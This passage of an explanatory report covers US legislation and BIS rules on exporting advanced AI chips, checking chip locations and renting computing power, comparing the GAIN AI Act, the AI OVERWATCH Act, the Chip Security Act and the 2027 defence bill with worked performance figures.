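# US legislation on AI chip sales, chip location checks and rented computing power

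## The chips, the existing controls and the bills before Congress

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, has set these controls by regulation since October 2022 and has tightened, loosened and rewritten them several times. In 2025 and 2026 members of Congress introduced a group of bills that would write parts of the policy into statute. The bills deal with who may buy advanced chips, how to check where exported chips are, and whether foreign customers may rent access to controlled chips over the internet. The negotiated annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, includes provisions on all three. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on that text, and none of the measures was law.

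### What an AI chip is and who handles it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that carries out many thousands of multiplications and additions at once, far more than an ordinary computer processor can. Neural networks require little other computation. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means multiplying them by other numbers that represent the user's text. Training means doing this over trillions of words and adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the model's predictions get slightly better. The best-known AI chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company. Its H200, which reached customers in 2024, and Blackwell, the generation after it, come up repeatedly in the debate in Congress.

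A single chip is no use for training a large model, as a rough calculation shows. Meta reported that Llama 3.1, its 405-billion-parameter model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Each of its Nvidia H100 chips, which calculate as fast as the H200 but have less memory, sustained roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on the job. One chip working alone would have needed

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 3,000 years.

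Meta used up to 16,384 of them at once, which brings the time down to a little under ten weeks.

Memory sets a limit too. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, but the parameters of that Llama model, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes. Training also requires storing several more numbers for each parameter, which record how to adjust it, so the total runs to thousands of gigabytes. The chips have to split the model among themselves and constantly exchange results over links much faster than an ordinary network, so chips scattered across many offices are a poor substitute for the same number in one building. Training a leading model outside the rules therefore takes chips in bulk and a building with the power to run them together, though running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

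A chip passes through many companies between the factory and the user. Nvidia and its rival AMD design chips, but TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn build the chips into servers, many of which are sold through distributors. The buyer may be a large cloud company (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) or a "neocloud", a newer kind of firm, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, mostly for their own data centres. Another company may own the building and provide space, power and cooling. The people who train a model on the chips may only rent them remotely, and a control on sales binds the seller and the buyer but does not automatically apply to these renters.

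### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS the authority to write the Export Administration Regulations, which include lists of controlled items, countries and named companies. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

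US rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on US equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory, including TSMC's, depends on such equipment. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico and then to the Gulf can therefore need a US licence at each step.

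The rules distinguish three kinds of movement. Suppose a US firm sells a server with eight H200s to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Sending the server from the United States to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian company later ships it to China, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the server stays in Malaysia but its user or purpose changes, that is an in-country transfer. Any of these can need a licence, depending on the chip, the place and the recipient. Diversion means moving a chip to a buyer or place that its permission does not allow.

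Now suppose the Malaysian company keeps the server in its rack and rents it by the hour to an engineer in Shanghai, who logs in over the internet. This is remote access. The rules on exports, re-exports and transfers mostly don't cover it, because they deal with the movement of goods and the company is selling only computing time.

BIS reviews licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the regulations set the starting point for the review. Under a *presumption of denial*, the agencies refuse the licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under *case-by-case review*, they start without a default answer and weigh the particular buyer, use and risk against stated criteria. A licence can be granted or refused under either approach. BIS can move a chip from one to the other by amending its own regulations, without a vote in Congress. Much of the pressure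 for legislation comes from how BIS has used this power.

### From the first controls to the H200 rule

BIS published the first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that crossed both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for data transfer speed between chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia reduced the transfer speed of its A100 and H100 and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

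The second round, on 17 October 2023, dropped the link-speed test. Its central measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both, so a company cannot change the score by quoting a different precision. A data-centre chip is controlled if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 on a small enough area of silicon. BIS added the area test so that buyers could not simply combine many small chips. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some forty more countries, including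 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China. Nvidia again designed a chip for the Chinese market around the thresholds. This chip, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just below a lower tier of controls that starts at 2,400.

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, and it sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could have continued buying almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained shut out. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore,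 would have been limited to a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP score.

Large cloud companies could exceed the ceilings if they accepted security conditions and limits on where they put their computing power. A company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least 75 per cent of its computing power in the United States and the allied group, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

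The rule would have tied big foreign data centres around the world to American conditions, and its main requirements were to start on 15 May 2025. Two days before that, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It said the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. The 2023 controls remained, but they left a large gap. A company could still ship the strongest chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, provided the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to suspect a forbidden use.

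Policy towards China also moved back and forth. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. By August it was granting licences. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers, with conditions attached. Blackwell chips stayed under the stricter policy. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026), a report from early December. Congress had no formal say in the decision to block the H20 or the decision to loosen controls on the H200.

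### What Congress has proposed

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve US customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. The bills use this term for China and a list of other states that differs from bill to bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the act with support from Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The sponsors attached it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed the NDAA every year for more than half a century, so it attracts proposals that might never get a vote of their own. In October 2025, the Senate approved its version of the NDAA, including the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20.

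The proposal was dropped in negotiations with the House. Faisal writes that Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that the final agreement left it out. President Trump signed that defence bill on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A year later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the proposal, a figure that comes from Banks himself.

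On the day of the signing, Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, which takes a different approach to chip sales. It would bar the strongest chips from countries of concern for a period and let Congress review other sales, but it does not address the order in which customers are served. Mast modeled it on the existing review of arms sales, which he cited in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, listed six original cosponsors, all Republicans. The committee advanced the bill on 21 January 2026, a few days after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), presented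 the bill as a way to put the security conditions of that new rule into statute.

The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the bill in the House, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads it in the Senate. Warren supports it and wants chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to, as Faisal quotes her. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026.

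The Remote Access Security Act, from Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would bring the use of controlled chips over a network under export control law. It has advanced further through the ordinary legislative process than the other standalone chip bills, passing the House 369–22 in January 2026. The margin suggests that the parties largely agree on the principle, but it is weaker evidence of how burdensome a working licence system would be, since the House did not have to design one to pass the bill.

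Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, sponsors it as S. 4281, and allied governments would have 150 days to bring their controls into line, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The bill does not regulate the sale or use of AI chips, but since the summer of 2026 Congress has considered it alongside the bills that do.

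### The route through the 2027 defence bill

In July 2026 Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act went in with it through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put forward. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had by then advanced versions of all three. It also reported that the ban on Blackwell-class chips had been shortened from two years to 18 months as a concession. The tech industry opposed all three bills to varying degrees, and the administration had taken no public position.

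The defence bill faced opposition that month over issues unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats refused to open debate on it because of its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, adds that House Republicans planned to combine it with the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter-identification bill, and that Trump had said he would sign no other bills until that act reached him.

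The chip measures began advancing again in the autumn, after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under US scrutiny. Their last known obstacle was the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls. Its chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, first publicly supported them on 3 December, in a Politico report that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the negotiators needed. As late as the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the restrictions on chipmaking equipment might wait until the following year, but the text released that evening included them.

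The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is named after the Alabama Republican who introduced it. Its nine divisions also cover the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, a Reuters report, put its length at more than 4,000 pages and found all three chip measures in it. They cite Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that the bill bans exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, requires the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement on remote access, and contains a softened MATCH Act. The 18-month period matches the July report. Faisal, writing four days before the release, also expected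 remote-access language, traced it to Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and placed it within the AI OVERWATCH Act. The defence bill therefore covers remote access, the subject of Lawler's bill, although his bill is not one of the three named measures.

| Measure | Subject | Lead sponsors | Votes | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | US buyers first | Sen. Banks, with Sen. Warren | Senate passed it within the fiscal 2026 defence bill, 77–20, October 2025 | Negotiators removed it in December 2025; not law |
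| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Use of chips over a network | Rep. Lawler | House, 369–22, January 2026 | Not law; the 2027 defence bill has its own remote-access provision |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Chip sales to countries of concern | Rep. Mast; Sen. Banks | House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it, 21 January 2026 | In the text of 8 December; not law |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447, S. 1705) | Location of exported chips | Rep. Huizenga; Sen. Cotton | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 2026 | In the text of 8 December; not law |
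| MATCH Act (S. 4281) | Chipmaking equipment and allies' controls | Sen. Ricketts | House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a version by July 2026 | In the text of 8 December, softened; not law |
| Fiscal 2027 defence bill | Carries the three measures above | Rep. Rogers | House passed an earlier version, 216–212, 22 July 2026; no vote yet on the negotiated text | Before the House; not law |

The defence bill was due at the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Reuters reported that the House might vote that week. The House and the Senate must pass identical wording, and the president must then sign the bill or let it become law without his signature. Overriding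 a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires, including the Remote Access Security Act, which received 369 votes. If the defence bill fails or loses its chip provisions before that date, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

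## What the texts say about chip sales: US buyers first and limits on China

The GAIN AI Act controls chip sales through the order in which a seller serves its customers, the BIS rule of January 2026 through a performance limit with a volume cap, and the AI OVERWATCH Act through a ban combined with notice to Congress. How each one treats a chip depends largely on the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

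### Scores for three Nvidia chips

Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because the model's developer has set those numbers to zero. TPP counts only dense speed, without the shortcut, and that is half the sparse figure. On 16-bit numbers the H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations a second, the H200 about 989 trillion and the B200, a Blackwell chip, about 2,250 trillion. Multiplying by the bit length gives:

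- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

By this measure one B200 equals about 2.3 H200s or 15 H20s.

TPP leaves out how quickly a chip can read its memory. This matters most when a trained model is answering users, because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces text. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H200's TPP, but it reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, 83 per cent of the H200's speed of about 4,800. It is therefore poor for training models but rather good for running them. The newer texts add limits on memory speed for this reason.

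They also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The H20 and H200 both have about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so their densities are 2.9 and 19.4.

### The GAIN AI Act: American orders first

The GAIN AI Act would have required a licence to ship an advanced chip to a country of concern. To get one, the seller would have had to certify that it had given US customers a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to buy the chips before the foreign customer. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of US orders for such chips, that the export would not foreseeably create one, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better price or terms than US customers.

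Suppose Nvidia had 10,000 H200s that a Chinese company wanted, and an American cloud company was waiting for 6,000. Nvidia would have had to offer the chips to the American company first, and it could not have signed the certificate for the other 4,000 while any other US customer was still waiting. After that it could have applied for a licence, but BIS could still have refused on security grounds, because the certificate was required for a licence but did not guarantee one.

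The act covered chips with high processing power and also chips that moved data quickly, so it included the H20. It applied to fewer countries as it went through the Senate. The first version applied to foreign buyers in general, including those in allied countries, and declared a policy of refusing licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The version in the Senate's defence bill put American customers ahead only of those in countries of concern, so a German buyer would no longer have had to wait behind American ones. *“America First” for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, dates that version to 9 October 2025.

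The sponsors also added an exemption for trusted US operators. An American company that met standards on security and ownership could have sent chips to its own data centres in most foreign countries without a licence. The exemption was valuable to the large cloud companies, which buy Nvidia chips for their data centres around the world. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act in late 2025, while Nvidia opposed it.

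### The January 2026 rule: a ceiling with conditions

A month after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted part of it by regulation. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January, the day it was published, with no public comment period. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip for a buyer in China or Macau must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

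The rule gives two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD lists the MI325X at 6,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and about 1,307 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900. The MI325X is therefore just below the limit. The H200 is further below it, and the B200 is far above it.

An applicant must also meet a series of conditions:

- It has enough supply that the export will not delay any existing or new US order, allowing for normal lead times. This applies to orders for any of its advanced chips, not only the model it wants to export.
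- The export will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50 per cent of shipments to customers in the United States for use there.
- The chips will not go to military or intelligence users, or to other users whom US rules forbid.
- The Chinese buyer has physical security and checks on its own customers, including those who log in remotely.
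- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export.

The supply conditions are close to the certificate in the GAIN AI Act. They leave out the act's price condition and its right of first refusal, so Nvidia doesn't have to offer a particular batch to American customers first. The condition on factory capacity is arguably stricter than anything in the act, because TSMC can use the same production lines and packaging equipment for several Nvidia chips. It is therefore hard to prove that a wafer used for China would not otherwise have been used for an American customer.

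The rule caps a product's shipments to China at 50 per cent of its shipments for use in the United States. The GAIN AI Act has no similar cap. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could ship up to 500,000 to China, with as much total processing performance (TPP) as about 220,000 B200s. The calculation includes all US shipments up to the date of the application, so the allowance is largest for a chip near the end of its commercial life, when American buyers have already bought most of what they want. Chips that an American company installs in Malaysia don't raise the allowance, because they are not for use in the United States. The rule's introduction states the cap in units, but its binding text states it in TPP. This makes no difference for a single model, but it could if an exporter combined several models in one calculation.

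A similar mismatch affects future chips. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it, but the binding text contains no such date. Nvidia could build a new chip with half the B200's speed, for a score of 18,000, and argue that it qualifies. It would first have to sell the chip in the United States, because the rule caps exports at half of US sales.

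Laboratory testing is meant to catch shipments of chips more powerful than those listed on the licence. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total. The paperwork estimate seems very low, since each application needs nine certifications and supporting data.

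The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies elsewhere remain under a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for its data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### The 25 per cent tariff

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but they must be exported from the United States, so Nvidia has to import them first, which incurs a tariff. On 14 January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the duty as the administration's way of implementing the 25 per cent fee in its arrangement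 with the chip companies.

Chips for American data centres, repairs and a wide range of other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through the United States to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge for processing a licence application. Taxing the chips when they enter the country raises the money without openly doing either. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to read the tariff and the export rule together. It says the combination rewards making chips in the United States but discourages assembling complex electronics there from foreign chips.

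### The AI OVERWATCH Act: a ban, a pause and a notice to Congress

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* exists in several versions. The U.S. Senate version, which Banks and Warren introduced with two more senators from each party, is a good guide to the design. It divides data-centre chips into two classes and requires a licence to send either class to a country of concern or to a company whose headquarters or parent is there.

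The wider class is "covered" chips. A chip is covered if it reaches a TPP of 4,800, has a lower TPP but a high enough density, or reaches a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20 is covered only because of its bandwidth, which shows why the sponsors included that test. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 line, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 required of chips under that line. But its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the threshold.

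"Restricted" chips are the strongest of these, and BIS would have to deny every licence for them. They include any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same number as in the January rule, and smaller chips with a density of 21 or more. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, a TPP of as little as 4,800 is enough, as is a lower TPP with a high enough density. BIS would have to refuse new chips with the scores of the A800 and H800. A new chip with the H20's scores would fall just short of these lines, so BIS could still license it, although the bill would cover it. The half-speed Blackwell chip that might qualify under the BIS rule would be illegal to sell to China under the bill, even though its TPP of 18,000 is lower than the older MI325X's 20,900.

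The bill would also pause sales of the H200. It would cancel existing licences for covered chips and require BIS to deny new applications within one business day. The denials would continue until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a report called the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The report would have to estimate China's chip production and determine whether China would slow its own chipmaking efforts if it could buy American chips. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so an administration could finish it quickly to resume sales or delay it indefinitely to keep the pause in place.

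After the pause, BIS would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days if it sent the notice between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually in recess. The notice would name the buyer and the quantity. BIS would also have to certify that the chips would not help the military, intelligence or surveillance services of the country concerned, and that the sale would not reduce the availability of chips or fast memory for American users or harm the US lead in total installed computing power. The certification on availability is based on the same idea as the GAIN AI Act, but the government makes it instead of the seller.

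The exemption for trusted US operators is here too, in detail. An approved American company could send covered chips abroad without the usual licence if it kept ownership and control of them, though not to China or other countries under US arms embargoes. It would have to:

- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States;
- limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10 per cent;
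- know its customers, and meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access;
- submit to yearly audits or attestations.

BIS would have 90 days to write the rules. The test on where computing power is located closely resembles the one the abandoned AI Diffusion rule set for American companies. The bill also asks BIS to consider extending the exemption to some allied countries, but allied companies would have no right to it.

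### From the House committee to the December text

Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that the House bill, which the committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress ultimate control over sales of powerful AI processors to adversaries. Mast's later attempt to add the measure to the House defence bill shows how that control would have worked. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June, is nearly identical to the Senate bill. Both include a 30-day waiting period, but only the amendment would stop BIS from issuing a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale during that period.

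The negotiated text of 8 December keeps the main structure. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it gives Congress power over advanced chip exports, and Faisal describes a 30-day window for blocking licences that the ban doesn't already rule out. The text also appears to write the administration's volume cap into law. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes a clause limiting shipments to China and Macau to 50 per cent of shipments to customers for use in the United States. The clause would fit the House committee's aim of putting conditions from the January rule into statute. It would limit H200 sales, but it also implies that Congress is prepared to allow some.

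The list of countries has changed between versions. Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern*, an online summary of the House bill, lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Senate bill removes Venezuela from the fixed list and lets the secretary of state add other countries under US arms embargoes. According to RIA Novosti, the December text lists Belarus.

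When the ban on Blackwell-class chips would end is less clear. In July, Banks's office reported a cut from two years to 18 months, but the Senate bill gives the ban no end date. It forbids BIS to change the performance thresholds until 24 months after the strategy report, and then allows a change only if it would not harm national security, BIS has consulted the committees, and a majority of the agencies that review export licences agree. Congress Docket gives this waiting period as 18 months. The two periods in the July account may therefore be the time before BIS could relax the ban, which would continue until BIS did so.

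A fixed ban that began in December 2026 would end automatically in mid-2028. Under a lock, the period would start only when Commerce delivered its report, and Blackwell chips would stay barred until the agencies voted to change the thresholds. Faisal's "at least 18 months" is consistent with a lock. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite, describes a ban for the next 18 months, which sounds more like a fixed term.

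The following table applies each design to the three chips, assuming a buyer in China. It uses the Senate bill for the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Chip | TPP | GAIN AI Act, Senate version | BIS rule of January 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Licence possible once US orders are met | Case-by-case review, with conditions | Paused until after the strategy report, then 30 days' notice to Congress |
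| H200 | about 15,800 | Same as the H20 | Case-by-case review, with conditions and the 50 per cent cap | Same as the H20 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Same as the H20, though BIS's own policy was to refuse | Presumption of denial | BIS must deny every licence |

The cap also applies to the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and hardly sells in the United States. Read literally, the rule would therefore leave the H20 with an allowance close to zero, even though it is much weaker than the H200.

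### Queue, ceiling or veto

The GAIN AI Act would have put US buyers ahead of Chinese ones, so its effect on sales to China depended on supply. It would have stopped nearly all of them in a shortage and none in a glut. It also had no way to distinguish an H20 from a B200. The act therefore makes much more sense as a way to supply American companies than as a way to keep the best chips from the Chinese military.

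Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the act would solve a problem that did not exist. The White House backed Nvidia's lobbying against it. The sponsors answered that American companies were waiting for chips while Nvidia courted Chinese buyers. Market data could show whether US buyers really lack chips, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. If Nvidia had no backlog, it could have signed the certificate and carried on selling. Its better argument was that a seller would have had to predict future orders under threat of penalties, and that American customers would have had a reason to order more chips than they needed, so as to delay a rival's delivery. The administration's position became harder to defend in January 2026, when BIS asked exporters for much the same certificate. After that, the administration could hardly object to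 the requirement itself, though it could still object to Congress making it permanent.

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, so a performance ceiling is much easier to apply than a test that depends on a hypothetical delay nobody can measure. But a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A Chinese company that can't buy 100,000 B200s could get the same TPP from about 230,000 H200s, though it would need more electricity, space and networking. A ceiling without a volume cap therefore raises the price of a large cluster more than it limits the cluster's size.

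The administration accepts a limit but wants to be free to change it. It has argued that selling China chips below the frontier keeps Chinese developers reliant on American technology and takes revenue away from Huawei. A limit fixed in law would stop serving that purpose as the frontier advanced. The sponsors can point to the January rule, which raised the permitted TPP several-fold on the day it appeared, without a vote or a comment period. BIS could do the same for Blackwell. The argument about reliance depends on whether American sales slow China's own chipmaking, and the Senate bill would make Commerce answer that question before sales resumed. The sponsors seem to have the stronger case here, at least for a temporary lock, because getting an answer first is worth a year or two of rigidity.

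In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked the congressional veto by endorsing a social media post that called the bill an attempt to undermine the president's authority. A more serious objection was that chip licences are part of the president's bargaining with Beijing, and that 30 days of public argument over each sale would make them less useful. Mast replied that Congress already reviews arms sales and that advanced chips belong in the same category. Nvidia seems to have become less opposed to such laws since then. According to Faisal, Banks challenged Jensen Huang at the December hearing for now saying that he was in favour of them.

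The record on arms sales suggests that Congress would not block many licences. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and then be signed by the president, whose administration would usually have wanted the sale. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. Arms sales law gives such resolutions a fast track in the Senate. The licensing section of Mast's amendment does not, so a majority leader could let the 30 days run out. The notice would fall far short of giving Congress ultimate control, but it could deter some applications because hostile committees would see the buyer's name, the quantity and the government's reasons before the chips left.

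## What the texts say about checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another forbidden destination. A limit on sales to China does little if a buyer in another country can pass the chips on. The sponsors have kept this aim since May 2025 but have rewritten nearly everything else, including what counts as a check and whether anyone has to tell the government when a chip fails a check.

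### From a tracker on the chip to a choice of methods

The bill of May 2025 would have required exporters, within 180 days of enactment, to fit every covered chip with a location verification mechanism before export. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, describes these mechanisms as built in. The text from the House Select Committee on China had a looser definition, which allowed any software, hardware, firmware (the basic software that runs a device) or physical security mechanism and gave no examples. But because the mechanism had to be fitted before export, an inspection would not have qualified, so the bill in effect required something on the chip itself.

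A replacement text came two months later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". It also listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism, two of which need nothing on the chip. It cut two subjects from the studies Commerce would later have to carry out: how to check what computations a chip is running, and how to alter the functions of chips that smugglers had acquired.

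In August 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed much the same language for the defence bill, in a draft that was still rough. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) includes the note "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" beside the power to keep records on exported chips. The draft would also have required Commerce to report a study's results within one year, although the study wasn't due for two.

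The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 kept the one-year deadline but dropped the requirement that Commerce demand proof of a chip's location. Commerce instead had to require a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes this wording and criticises the bill's deadlines as far too long.

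Huizenga offered another amendment in June 2026, which the U.S. House of Representatives published in full. The table compares it with the 2025 texts.

| Text | Covered chips | Deadline | Required check | Duty to report | Later studies and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, May 2025 | AI chips and computers on the BIS control list, or similar products | 180 days | Location verification fitted before export | Licence holders must promptly report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any stronger mechanism it finds appropriate |
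| Drafts, July and August 2025 | The same, but Commerce can limit the list to chips marketed for AI data centres | One year | Location verification by one of several methods | The same | Study within two years; no duty to require kill switches, geofencing or hardware-based trackers |
| Amendment, June 2026 | Listed or equivalent products, if designed or marketed for data centres | One year | Reliable verification of whether a chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern | Optional: Commerce may include one in its rule | Study within two years, then yearly for three years; Commerce may require improvements; no duty to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to chips |

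Faisal expected the December text to make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring. That expectation is closer to the later drafts than to the first. The June amendment describes in the most detail how such a system would run, though the December wording would override it wherever the two differ.

The June amendment takes its list of chips from existing export categories: 3A090 for AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and several categories ending in ".z" for products that reach the same performance but belong elsewhere on the control list. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and anything not meant for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4,800 but is a gaming card, so it would need no check. The H20 falls just short of the 3A090 thresholds, so it would need a check only if Commerce found it "substantially similar" to a listed chip.

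### What counts as a check, and who chooses

An inspector could visit the data centre and count the chips. The June amendment calls this a periodic on-site audit or inventory, which must take place at the destination the US government approved.

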